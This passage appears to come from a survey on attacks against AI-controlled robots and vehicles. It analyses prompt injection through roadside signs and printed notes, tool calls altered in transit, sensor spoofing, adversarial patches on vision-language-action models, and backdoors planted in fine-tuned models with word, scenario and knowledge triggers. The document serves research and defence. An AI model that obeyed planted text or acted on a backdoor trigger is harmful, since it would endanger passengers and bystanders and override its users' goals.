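The layers are mainly an aid to reading. The external information layer fits badly because it includes the world state, which the robot computes from its own sensors. An analyst can ignore the layers, because the questions lead directly to the entry points.

### One sign, taken through the questions

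Suppose the sign carries a printed order to stop, and the person who put it up had no other contact with the car. This person never touched the training data or any component, so the answer to question 1 is no. The answer to question 2 is also no, because the passenger sets the destination through an app and a sign has no authority to change it. The text did not come from memory, a document or a tool, so the answer to question 3 is no. The answer to question 4 is yes, because the text is content in the scene that the sensor reads correctly. The analyst records the physical semantic environment as the entry point and puts perception, planning and the action interface on the path.

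Attacks with different entry points can make a car brake equally hard. If an attacker shines a laser into the camera and the car reacts to an obstacle that isn't there, the analyst's first yes is at question 5. If malware adds a pedestrian to the car's list of nearby objects, the first yes is at question 6. If an attacker sends a braking command straight to the motor controller, it is at question 12.

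The target can be harder to identify when an attack's effects last. Suppose the car's model stores the sign's text in its memory, and the car stops at the same place the next day, after the sign is gone. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) describes this kind of persistence in its analysis of a ground robot that gets its plans from a language model in the cloud. Hostile text saved in the robot's session memory can return each time the software builds a new prompt.

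An investigator who has only the second day's log will find the text in memory and answer yes to question 3. The correct answer is no, because the text *originated* on the sign, but only the first day's records could show that. In the design that Nagaraja and colleagues studied, no component kept logs protected against tampering, so an investigator could not reliably trace an unsafe movement to a particular instruction, plan or sensor reading. Because identifying the entry point depends on knowing the attack's history, it may remain unknown if the robot's records are poor. Engineers also need the memory listed on the propagation path, because taking down the sign does not erase what the car has stored.

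### What the counts measure

Liu and colleagues applied these categories to 58 attack records and 61 defence records. Their coding table for attacks lists every label on each record but doesn't mark which one is the entry point. Most rows list the labels in numerical order, but the order gives a hint in the three that don't, where the first label is a plausible entry point. The middle column below shows how often each label comes first.

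| Entry point | Attack records with this label | Attack records that list it first | Defence records with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, data and supply chain | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| User instructions | 15 | 13 | 8 |
| Context and memory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Physical semantic environment | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Perception and sensors | 29 | 14 | 20 |
| World state | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Reasoning | 12 | 2 | 10 |
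| Planning | 17 | 0 | 22 |
| Action interface | 29 | 0 | 46 |
| Middleware and network | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Robot-to-robot communication | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Execution control | 5 | 0 | 18 |

The 58 attack records carry 149 labels between them, or about 2.6 each. If $n_j$ is the number of records with label $j$, the twelve shares add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{12} \frac{n_j}{58} = \frac{149}{58} \approx 257\%$$

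The percentages total more than 100% because some attacks have multiple labels. The 50% for perception and the 50% for the action interface may overlap, so together they don't necessarily account for every attack.

A record can have several labels either because a single attack passes through several components, as when a malicious request changes a plan and then a tool call, or because the paper tests several attacks. *RIPA* (2026), a study of prompt injection against robots that run the middleware ROS 2, covers text in images, speech, and laser-scanner data converted into a description of the robot's state. It has four labels, largely because it tests different entry points. The labels alone don't distinguish it from a paper about one attack that crosses four boundaries.

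Liu and colleagues describe two peaks in attack research, at perception and at action, and explain the second partly by attackers who manipulate a model's action outputs directly. But none of the 29 records with the action label lists it first, and 22 of them concern VLAs, which output actions. Almost any attack that works on such a model will show up in its actions, whether it began with a patch, a poisoned recording or a spoken instruction. The action peak probably reflects where researchers observe the damage in VLAs more than where attackers get in.

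Counting only first labels gives a different result, with training data and supply chains tied with perception at 14 records each, followed by user instructions at 13. This count is only suggestive, because the labels in most rows may simply be listed in numerical order. Blindfold has "jailbreaking" in its title, and Liu and colleagues normally assign jailbreaks to user instructions, but its first label is reasoning and none of its labels is user instructions. A separate column for the entry point would make clear where each attack begins.

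Neither column measures risk. Liu and colleagues attribute the many papers on perception and action partly to the popularity of VLAs and to the ease of building benchmarks for images and movements. The count of 6 for middleware and networks is low partly because they chose not to include all conventional research on robot security. Only 5 of the 58 records come from the group of papers about networks and other supporting systems that may not involve a large model.

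The defence counts need a separate reading because a defence with the action label usually checks a command shortly before the robot carries it out. Such a check may catch the results of a patch, a jailbreak or a poisoned model. Developers therefore have good reason to put one there, which makes the figure of 46 of 61 less surprising. However, Liu and colleagues point out that a monitor which recognizes a dangerous movement may still miss a forged world state or a poisoned memory. It can also stop the robot so often that the robot becomes useless.

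### A tool call altered on its way to the robot

Some robots send their observations to a language model in the cloud, which returns tool calls. An attacker between the robot and the model can intercept a tool call and replace it.

Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025), in *From Prompts to Motors*, tested such attacks on a commercial robot vacuum cleaner, to which they had added a small computer connected to ChatGPT and an object detector. Their attacker could read, insert and alter the messages between the robot and the language model. Of the four scenarios they tried with three versions of ChatGPT, two used prompt injection and two manipulated the model's output. The attacker overrode motor commands and sent users false reports about the robot. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* gives an example of output manipulation in which the model orders the robot to stop cleaning and an attacker changes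 the order to "continue".

Read literally, the twelve questions contradict the rest of Liu and colleagues' scheme when applied to the altered order. The attacker did not touch the training data, the user's request, the sensors or the plan, so the answers to the first eight questions are no. Question 9 is whether the attacker directly changed a tool call, and the answer is yes. The analyst stops there, records the action interface and never reaches question 10, about networks. But Liu and colleagues' table of mechanisms assigns interception to the network, and their record of the vacuum cleaner experiment lists the network first and the action interface second.

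The literal reading also separates attacks that should be grouped together. From the same position on the network, an attacker could alter a camera image on its way to the model, which would lead to question 5, or the list of objects in the room, which would lead to question 6. These count as different entry points, but a cryptographic signature on each message would let the receiver detect either change.

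Liu and colleagues can reasonably reply that annotators are instructed to pick the first *direct* point of attack, and that an entry point is defined as the earliest boundary on which the attacker can act. In this case the attacker acted on the network link, which made the tool call false. On this reading the answer to question 9 is no, the answer to question 10 is yes, and the action interface goes on the path, which agrees with both tables.

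The reply gives the right classification, but it is hard to apply. Swapping one command for another looks like a direct change to a tool call, so two careful analysts could easily answer question 9 differently. The problem comes from the order of the questions, which follows the robot's cycle from sensing to action and places middleware after the action interface. In a robot that depends on the cloud, messages cross a network on the way to the model and again on the way back, so the network has no single place in that cycle.

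Moving the network question up to second place would solve this case but create a problem in another. If someone stole an operator's password and typed in a harmful task, the attack would be classified under credentials, whereas the present order of questions puts it under user instructions. That is defensible, because the theft came first, but it would put a typed instruction to hit a person in the same class as a forged network packet. A better solution is to record the place and the altered information separately. The vacuum cleaner's entry would then read "network link; tool call". This would be a small change, because Liu and colleagues already tell analysts to consider both the location of the corruption and the form of the information.

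Nagaraja and colleagues avoid the choice by drawing the robot's data flows and classifying threats at each point where a flow crosses a trust boundary. Under their scheme, the altered order is tampering with the flow of plans and tool calls from the cloud model. The flow includes both the connection and what travels over it. But this classification depends on the system's layout, because the crossing would not exist if the model ran on the robot itself.

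Some attacks do not enter through the model, even when it is harder to agree on where they do enter. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* discusses the vacuum cleaner attacks under prompt injection, but that label fits only the two scenarios in which the attacker tried to influence the model. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) draws the distinction for programs that write code. In prompt injection, the attacker tries to influence what the model decides. In the attack studied there, the model can give a harmless answer that is later changed by a router, a service that passes requests and answers between customers and model providers. Because the change happens after the model has answered, even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not prevent it.

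Routers are a difficult case for network defences as well. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, a router ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so the whole exchange passes through it in readable form. The customer's software cannot check whether the answer it receives is exactly what the provider sent. A robot that used a router would be in the same position. Its entry point would still fall under question 10, as an external service, even though nobody had broken into the connection.

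A false command can also come from the model itself. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) studied backdoors in language models that control robots through structured commands. Liu and colleagues classify this work under the model and its supply chain first, with the action interface as a later label. The command that reaches the motors could be identical to one an attacker altered on the network, but a signature check would accept the backdoored model's command because the model did issue it.

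### When the model has no visible plan

Questions 6, 7 and 8 concern the world state, the reasoning and the plan, which may not exist as separate quantities in a car with an end-to-end driving system. The meaning of "the first compromised boundary" may be unclear when nobody can locate the system's internal boundaries.

Liu and colleagues answer that different systems need not have the same modules. An analyst looks for trust boundaries, and an end-to-end model still has an input side and an output side. This works well for classifying entry points. If a system has no plan, an attacker can't enter through one, so little is lost if question 8 never applies. A laser pointed at the camera enters through the sensors in both a modular car and an end-to-end car. The coding table fits this view, since only 1 of its 25 VLA records has the planning label, compared with 16 of the 33 other records.

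The propagation path loses more detail. For an end-to-end car, it would go from the camera to the steering with a gap between them. That gap is best entered as "not observable", because guessing at a corrupted plan would make the record look more certain than the evidence allows. Developers face the same gap when they look for a place to put a check. Liu and colleagues want future VLAs to output information such as their uncertainty and the safety cost of an action, so that separate software can monitor them.

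Question 7, about reasoning and internal representations, is harder to justify keeping. In the TRAP attack, a printed patch changes the reasoning a VLA produces before it acts. Liu and colleagues treat perception as the input surface and reasoning as the internal target. This is the right result, and it follows from the order of the questions. By the same logic, any attack that reaches the reasoning through a camera or an instruction will be classified at an earlier question.

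They also want to separate attacks that happen to disturb a model's internal representations from attacks designed to do so. The distinction is reasonable, but it concerns how the attacker designed the input, so it belongs with the mechanism. Liu and colleagues themselves worry that the category could become a catch-all that no evidence could disprove.

Question 7 is clearly useful when a system's reasoning is passed outside the model that produced it. In some robots, one program could write out its reasoning as text and another could turn that text into movements. An attacker able to edit the text between the two programs would have an entry point, and an investigator could compare what the first program wrote with what the second received.

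## Attacks through sensors and the physical surroundings

An attacker could make a self-driving car brake unnecessarily by firing laser pulses into its distance sensor, placing an oddly shaped object on the road, or putting up a sign that orders it to stop. None of these attacks requires access to the car's software, but each causes an error at a different stage. The laser pulses make the sensor report an object that isn't there. The sensor measures the shaped object correctly, but the model misclassifies it. The camera and model both process the sign correctly, but the car wrongly obeys it.

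| Case | What the sensor delivers | What goes wrong | Defence that addresses the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| False signal | A wrong measurement | The sensor accepts the attacker's signal as real | Sensors that recognize genuine signals; comparison with other sensors |
| Misread object | A correct measurement of a real object or marking | The model draws the wrong conclusion | Models that withstand altered objects; comparison with other sensors |
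| Wrongly obeyed text | A correct image of real text | The model gives the text authority that it doesn't have | Rules about whose text may change the task |

A defence against one of these attacks may not protect against the others. For example, a sensor that rejects every foreign pulse will still capture an accurate image of an adversarial patch.

Liu and colleagues separate text from false signals and patches, which their ordered questions group under perception and sensors on the grounds that both corrupt the raw observation. They argue that text needs checks on its source and authority, whereas corrupted sensing needs robust perception. But a photograph of a printed patch accurately records what is on the wall, so the patch doesn't corrupt the raw observation. Better sensor hardware can stop a false signal but not a patch, which is a good reason to put them in separate classes.

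### Where a measurement becomes false

In a sensor, a transducer turns light, sound or motion into a voltage, which circuits then amplify, filter and digitize. Light from an attacker's laser produces the same kind of voltage as light from a lamp. *Sensor Security* (2022), a survey, attributes sensors' vulnerability mainly to the fact that the physical signal reaches the transducer unencrypted.

Yan, Shin and colleagues formalized this in 2020, in a paper that later work on sensor attacks cites, including *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026). They describe each part of the chain by a transfer function, which gives the part's output for any input, and add a term for the attacker's interference at each stage. In simplified form:

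$$y_0 = x, \qquad y_i = f_i(y_{i-1} + a_i)$$

Here $x$ is the physical quantity that the sensor is meant to measure, $f_i$ is the transfer function of part $i$, and $a_i$ is what the attacker adds at that point. The last $y_i$ is the measurement. If every $a_i$ is zero, the measurement reflects $x$ without interference, however unusual $x$ is. A printed patch changes $x$ itself, while a laser shone into the receiver adds $a_1$ without changing $x$. Electromagnetic waves that induce a voltage in the wiring behind the transducer add a later term.

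The definition of $x$ settles some borderline cases. Loud sound can shake the tiny moving mass inside a motion sensor, making the sensor report a rotation. The mass really does move, but the signal is false because the sensor is meant to measure the drone's rotation, which hasn't changed. If an attacker plays a spoken command through a loudspeaker, the microphone correctly measures a real sound, so the attack is closer to a spoken jailbreak. The signal is false if radio interference makes the microphone's circuit register words that nobody spoke.

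Replayed sensor data is harder to detect because the measurements were correct when they were recorded. Checking the values alone will not reveal that they are out of date. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that delayed or replayed data may look valid unless the system has trusted timestamps and can authenticate the source.

### False positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. These signals are weak when they reach the ground, and civilian signals have a public format, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. In June 2012, a University of Texas at Austin team led by Todd Humphreys demonstrated this on a small helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico. While the drone was hovering, the false signals made its navigation software calculate that it was rising. The drone descended to compensate,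 and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash.

The drone's controller responded as designed to the position it received. The attackers didn't need to know about a learned model, and the same attack would threaten a drone without one. *SoK* (2022), a review of spoofing against robotic vehicles, called GPS (the American navigation satellites) spoofing more mature than other kinds.

A drone can check its position from satellite navigation against readings from its motion sensors, since a sudden jump in position should come with a matching acceleration. An attacker may evade this check by shifting the false position slowly, so that the mismatch looks like normal sensor drift.

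Robots that navigate without satellites often find their position by matching laser scans to a map that they build as they go. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) attacks this process by injecting false points into the scans, and the attack was effective whatever the shape of the surroundings. The paper also proposes a defence based on motion sensing, which suppressed the abrupt errors in position. The attacker has to know the laser sensor's scan pattern, and according to the paper, the attack would probably be less successful against newer sensors that send their pulses at random times.

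### False echoes in LiDAR

LiDAR measures distance with light. The sensor emits a laser pulse, waits for the echo and calculates

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $d$ is the distance, $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the time between pulse and echo. A pulse that arrives 40 nanoseconds after emission gives a distance of 6 metres, whether it bounced off a car or came from an attacker's laser. Repeated in many directions, these measurements give a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions in which a model looks for cars and people.

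The best-known early attack is by Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques for Connected and Autonomous* (2020), experiments in 2019 showed that the learned object detector made LiDAR difficult to spoof with false pulses alone. Cao and colleagues therefore calculated which false points would make the detector report an obstacle. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) reports that the attack produced a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of a car running Baidu Apollo, and the 2020 survey cites a success rate of 75%.

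This attack combined a false signal with the kind of calculation that produces adversarial examples. It still belongs with the false signals because the points corresponded to nothing on the road, and a sensor that rejected the pulses would have stopped it regardless of the model. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) showed that an attacker could create a false car nearby without any knowledge of the model, so the model's weakness was more general than it first seemed. The paper also proposed a defence, CARLO, which uses the fact that a solid car blocks the laser light from reaching whatever is behind it, while a handful of false points does not. Developers can add CARLO without changing their models.

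Researchers had previously tested LiDAR spoofing on only one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) measured what attackers could do against nine popular LiDARs from two generations and against three major types of object detector. Using better optics and electronics, they confirmed the attacker abilities that earlier papers had assumed for the VLP-16, but those assumptions did not hold for the eight newer sensors. Newer sensors may emit pulses at random moments, so an attacker can't time a false echo, or give each pulse an identifying pattern.

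IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* reports that the same team's lasers could still hide real objects from both generations, despite the protection against false ones. Timing explains the difference, because an attacker has to place each pulse at the right moment to create a false car, but may only need to drown out the true echoes with many others to hide a pedestrian. Hiding objects is usually more dangerous than faking them, since the car may fail to brake for a person rather than brake for nothing.

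*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that the protections in modern LiDARs still leave pedestrians undetected under jamming attacks. It tries to recover the true scene from the full record of the light received, which many had considered practically impossible. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip designed to use only the echoes of its own laser. Because attackers can adapt to timing fingerprints, the chip chooses new random parameters for each shot. The defence is designed for an attacker who knows how it works but cannot predict those parameters.

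The 2019 result is therefore outdated for current sensors, but only for attacks that add false objects. "LiDAR spoofing" is too broad a category for a single success rate, so a useful record also gives the sensor's generation and whether the attacker added or removed an object.

Robots controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs) depend more on cameras and microphones. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied physical sensor attacks on these models and ways to make them more robust. Li and colleagues cite this work as an example of attacks in which physical signals, such as light patterns aimed at a camera, corrupt the data before any digital processing. A filter on the user's instructions would not detect such an attack. An end-to-end robot also has no list of detected objects to compare with a second sensor, so more of the defence has to come from the sensor or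 the model's training.

### Real objects and markings that the model misreads

Lane-keeping systems detect the lane in camera images and steer the car to stay in it. In *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed road patches that look like dirt but mislead the lane model. Because the car's steering changes the images that follow, they had to design the patches for a whole sequence of images. In preliminary tests on a state-of-the-art system, the car crossed its lane boundary in as little as 1.3 seconds, which leaves a driver little time to take over. The team developed the work further in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020).

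The camera's image of the road was accurate, so improving the camera would not help. Developers could train the model on such patches or compare the lane it detects with a map. The patch can't alter the map, so a sudden bend in the detected lane would be suspicious where the map shows a straight road.

### What sensor fusion can and cannot do

Many vehicles combine several types of sensor, which Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues call multi-sensor fusion. A car with both a camera and LiDAR seems harder to fool than a car with only one of them. This assumes that an attacker does not or cannot attack all the sensors at once, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*.

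Cao and colleagues defeated camera-LiDAR fusion with a single object. The shape of a traffic cone determines both how it looks to a camera and where laser pulses bounce off it, so changing the shape affects both sensors. They searched for shapes that both sensors would miss, including the broken cone described earlier, then 3D-printed the objects and recorded them with real cameras and LiDAR. The attack also worked across different fusion methods.

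Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that a camera system misses one cone in 100, and so does a LiDAR system. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same cone is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or one in 10,000. An attacker who designs a cone for both systems makes the misses coincide, and the calculation no longer applies. Fusion still helps against accidents, and against attackers who can reach only one sensor. Laser pulses fired into the LiDAR, for example, leave the camera image intact, and a careful system can notice the conflict. It then needs a rule for which sensor to believe. If it always trusts the LiDAR on distance, it may brake anyway.

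Sensor data alone may not show which kind of attack took place. The 2022 *SoK* lists laser projection, altered shapes and placed objects as three ways to give a LiDAR system the same false points. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* describes an attack in which an object on a car's roof hid the whole car from LiDAR perception with an 80% success rate. An investigator who sees only that a car was missing from the point cloud can't tell whether to look for a laser or for an object on the roof.

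### Patches against robot arms

Attacks with printed patches have moved from cars to vision-language-action (VLA) models. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) compared patches and printed text on these models and found that patches became more effective as the attacker's knowledge increased. On OpenVLA, an open-source model, patches and text had comparable effects.

Newer patches do more damage, at least in simulation. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested several on four groups of simulated tasks. The attackers designed their patches for only one of the groups. Under the VLA-Hijack patch, OpenVLA completed 0 to 7% of the tasks in each group, and $\pi_0$, another open model, completed 8 to 40%. The paper also introduced an attack that adds a second robot arm to the scene. Under this attack, OpenVLA completed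 at most 7% of the tasks in any group, and $\pi_0$ completed 25 to 61%.

The proposed defence compares the camera image with readings from the robot's joint sensors. This is also a form of sensor fusion, but joint sensors provide a better check on the camera than LiDAR does. The cone could deceive LiDAR because LiDAR also observes the outside world, whereas joint sensors measure the robot's own body, and nothing printed on a table can change their readings. However, the check can only cover errors that concern the robot's body. It would miss a patch that makes a cup look like a bowl, because that error doesn't conflict with the position of the arm.

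Training can also help. *VLAGuard* (2026) reports that patches raised OpenVLA's failure rate to 100% in simulation and that protective training reduced it to 25.9%. In 2,000 trials on real robots under severe patch attacks, the training raised average success from 23.0% to 67.4%. The trained robots still failed about one task in three, which is too often for them to be safe near a patch without supervision.

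Evidence from other physical tests is less clear. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) moved its patches from simulation to a two-armed robot for five tasks and reports that success rates "dropped by" 81.4% and 82.2% for two models, compared with simulation. The wording could refer to the robot's success at its tasks or to the attacker's, so the patches may have survived printing and changing light either well or poorly. *Physical AI* reports that most attacks on VLAs in one evaluation caused untargeted failures or frozen movements, so the attacker could disrupt the robot's work more easily than direct it.

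### CHAI: signs for drones and cars

A robot that uses a vision-language model can read text in front of it, including street names and instructions written by a stranger. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs that exploit this ability and tested them on drones and vehicles.

The paper's attacker can place a sign where the camera will see it but cannot touch the vehicle or alter the camera feed. The paper calls the attack black-box because the attacker only queries the model, but the attacker also knows the system prompt. Robey and colleagues used "grey-box" for a robot whose system prompt and architecture the attacker knew. Access to the model's parameters brought no significant improvement.

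The design has two stages. A language model first proposes short phrases and learns from the target model's responses which ones work. A search then chooses a phrase and its colours together. If $I_1, \ldots, I_n$ are images of the scene, $p$ is the robot's prompt and $g(I_i, \pi)$ is an image with the sign $\pi$ added, the search looks for

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i, \pi)) = y_i^t\big]$$

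which counts the images for which the model $f$ gives the attacker's intended answer $y_i^t$. The sum makes the sign work from many viewpoints, since the attacker can't know exactly which image the camera will take.

The table shows how often two models, GPT-4o and the open InternVL2.5, gave the intended answer. The drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing or find a police car, and the self-driving car had to decide what to do at a crossing.

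| Task | Model | No sign, new images | Sign, images used in its design | Sign, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 73% | 71% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 22% | 66% | 52% |
| Drone tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 92% | 91% |
| Drone tracking | InternVL | 15% | 93% | 67% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% | 82% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33% | 55% | 51% |

The column without a sign shows that InternVL gave the attacker's answer by mistake on a third of the new driving images, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points there. GPT-4o was much more accurate without a sign but much easier to hijack, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading ability. Other published figures differ slightly, with the paper's introduction giving 95.5% for tracking and UC Santa Cruz's account giving 68.1% for landing.

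These percentages refer to answers, not crashes. In a separate flight simulation, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the roof with debris in 92% of runs with a sign. The team also tested printed signs on a small robotic car with another robot in its way. GPT-4o ordered the car forward in 88% of cases with the sign on the other robot, 93% with the sign beside it and 4% without a sign. InternVL did so in 54%, 42% and 17% of cases, respectively. One of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the obstacle and the danger of a collision, but interpreted the sign as meaning that it was safe to proceed.

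### Printed notes in a robot's workspace

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary notes, whereas CHAI uses a search to produce its signs. The researchers set up a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets under a robot arm, and put a printed note below the baskets. Three models received photographs of the table from above and had to plan where to put a piece of fruit. The arm did not carry out the plans, so the results cover only the models' decisions about a real workspace.

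The experiment used 20 hostile notes, three table layouts and three wordings of the command, with ten trials of each combination. A friendly note with no instructions never caused the errors the attackers wanted. The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. All three models predate 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

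Success depended heavily on the kind of note. Notes that looked like ordinary labels on the table never worked. Notes that claimed to come from the system, an operator or a safety authority worked in 57 to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Notes that replaced the sorting rule worked only when the operator's command had stated a rule to replace, and then in 38% of trials with Gemini and 20% with GPT-4o.

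In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. This is good evidence for treating obeyed text as a separate case, since the models had plainly read the words and then followed them. The percentages Samarakoon and colleagues report don't support their argument that Qwen resisted mainly because it paid less attention to text, and that it complied whenever it mentioned a note. Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of failed attacks, or about 345 trials, and followed it in 90 trials. That means it followed about 21% of the notes it mentioned, compared with about 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. These shares are approximate because a keyword search identified the mentions, but Qwen seems to have been better at rejecting notes and to have mentioned them less often.

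### Defences against obeyed text

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences on the same notes. The figures show how often the attacks still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| An instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| A second query that checks the plan against the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
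| Software that covers all text before the model sees the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text may be a complete solution for a robot that never has to read, but a robot that fetches medicine or finds shelves in a warehouse needs the labels. Burbano and colleagues raise the same objection for cars, which have to understand people who direct traffic with signs around an accident. They also doubt that authentication can solve the problem outside closed settings. A household robot can learn whose orders to accept, but a car on a public street will meet strangers who have good reason to stop it.

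Liu and colleagues suggest checking what a text is allowed to change, because even a harmless sentence may wrongly override the user's goal. For example, a roadside sign might be allowed to slow a car down but not to change its destination or switch off a safety rule. This limits the damage while letting the robot keep using written information, although a false order to stop could still block a road.

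The chance of success for such an attack is the product of two factors:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{text read}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{text read})$$

Authority rules reduce the second factor. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) measures only that factor, because it adds the hostile text directly to the robot's list of observations instead of having a camera read it. The paper therefore treats its success rates as an upper limit. Comparing these rates with those for CHAI's robotic car, whose camera had to read a printed sign in poor light, would be misleading.

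### A projected pedestrian

The images of people that Nassi and colleagues projected onto roads are harder to classify because a projector emits light, as a spoofing laser does, which makes the image resemble a false signal. Each image is a misread object, even though it is only a picture made of light, because the attacker changed $x$ in the notation used above. The projector lights the road, and the camera correctly records a bright, person-shaped area on it. A second camera beside the first would record the same thing.

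The classification helps in choosing a defence. Authenticating the camera would not stop a projected pedestrian, but a LiDAR sensor would measure flat tarmac where the pedestrian appears to stand. Sensor fusion should therefore work much better against the projection than against the specially shaped cone. It helps only if the car gives the LiDAR enough weight, which a cautious designer may hesitate to do when a camera detects a pedestrian.

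Small changes to the attack change its class. If the attacker aimed the projector straight into the lens, the camera could register an image where the road was empty, and its signal would be false. If the attacker projected a written order onto a wall, the car could read the order correctly but wrongly follow it. Each version uses the same equipment, so a classification by equipment would miss these differences.

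### Signs that are both legible and optimized

CHAI's signs contain plain words, which suggests that the model follows the text as an instruction. However, a search also tuned the signs' colours against the model, which is how attackers design patches. In one of its driving examples, a sign failed in its original colours but succeeded with the same word after a slight change of colour. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) combines the two approaches, strengthening visual instructions with more forceful wording and with optimized noise.

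Burbano and colleagues measured how much the words and the colours each contributed by testing each without the other. For drone landing with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 6% of cases with a poorly chosen phrase in optimized colours, 26% with good phrases in plain colours, and 73% with the full design. For drone tracking, the figures were 0%, 87% and 92%. The attack rarely or never worked without a well-chosen phrase, while optimized colours helped greatly in landing but only a little in tracking.

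Such a sign is best classified as text in the surroundings, with its optimized appearance recorded as part of the mechanism. Rules about which sources have authority to instruct the system address the larger cause, but developers shouldn't test them only on plain black-and-white signs, which may understate what an attacker can achieve. If the optimized noise still worked with the words removed, the sign would be an ordinary adversarial patch and the rules wouldn't apply.

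### Text that misinforms or delays

Some hostile text gives a model false information rather than an order. In CHAI's landing test, the sign stated that a dangerous roof was safe, and in the tracking test it labelled a civilian car as a police car. The model treated these false statements as true. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies the same weakness in a simulated household robot, where printed text makes a model mistake an object for whatever the text names. It cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which handwritten labels reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points on average.

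These cases fall between misread objects and obeyed text, since the model reads the words correctly but misidentifies the thing they are attached to. A ban on orders from strangers would not prevent them. The robot has to treat the label as a claim and check it against the object's shape or another source. Ordinary labels may have had no effect in the fruit-sorting experiment because the operator had already named the basket or stated the rule, so the model did not need a label to decide. The drone, however, had to judge for itself which roof was safe.

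*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes scene text that makes a robot's model reason for too long. The attack can work even if the robot neither obeys nor believes the text and eventually decides correctly, because a decision to brake is of little use if it comes too late. Authority rules and fact-checking would not address this, and a fact-check could add to the delay. A time limit on the model's reasoning would help if the robot has a safe action to take when time runs out.

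## Attacks on training data, models and instructions

Unlike a roadside attacker, someone who corrupts a car's driving model can do it from another country and a year in advance. Attackers can corrupt a robot through its training data, a fine-tuned or downloaded model, text that it stores and rereads, or its current instruction. Corruption introduced later in this sequence usually affects fewer tasks and is easier to remove.

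| When the corruption enters | What the attacker changes | What it can affect | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Recordings from which the model learns | Every robot that runs the model | Clean the data and train again |
| Fine-tuning or download | The model's weights, before the customer installs them | Every customer who installs that copy | Install a trusted copy |
| Stored context and memory | Examples, notes or documents that the model rereads | Every later task that uses the altered text | Delete the text |
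| Current instruction | One command | One task | Refuse or cancel the task |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLAs, classifies all the existing backdoors it lists as data poisoning. One of these is *BadVLA* (2025), in which a customer pays an outside company to train a model and the attacker works inside that company. The attacker can add poisoned examples, but can also change the loss function and the training procedure. The attack belongs in the second row because the customer could check every recording it supplied, find nothing wrong and still receive a backdoored model.

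### Planting a backdoor and setting it off

To use a backdoor, an attacker must plant the hidden behaviour and later present the trigger. Liu and colleagues record these two acts separately, which is useful because planting and triggering can require very different access, and even different people.

Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, planted backdoors in much the same way each time but varied the trigger. In their attack, BALD, someone fine-tunes a language model for driving or housework, hides a backdoor in it and publishes it on a site where developers download models. The attacker can then set it off in three ways:

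- A word trigger is a rare phrase in the text that the model receives. The attacker has to break into the running system to insert it.
- A scenario trigger is a situation in the world, such as a grey rubbish bin ahead of the car. The attacker only has to put the bin there.
- A knowledge trigger is a phrase hidden in a database from which the robot retrieves advice. The attacker adds an accurate entry about a particular situation and includes the phrase. When the robot meets that situation, its own software fetches the entry and sets off the backdoor.

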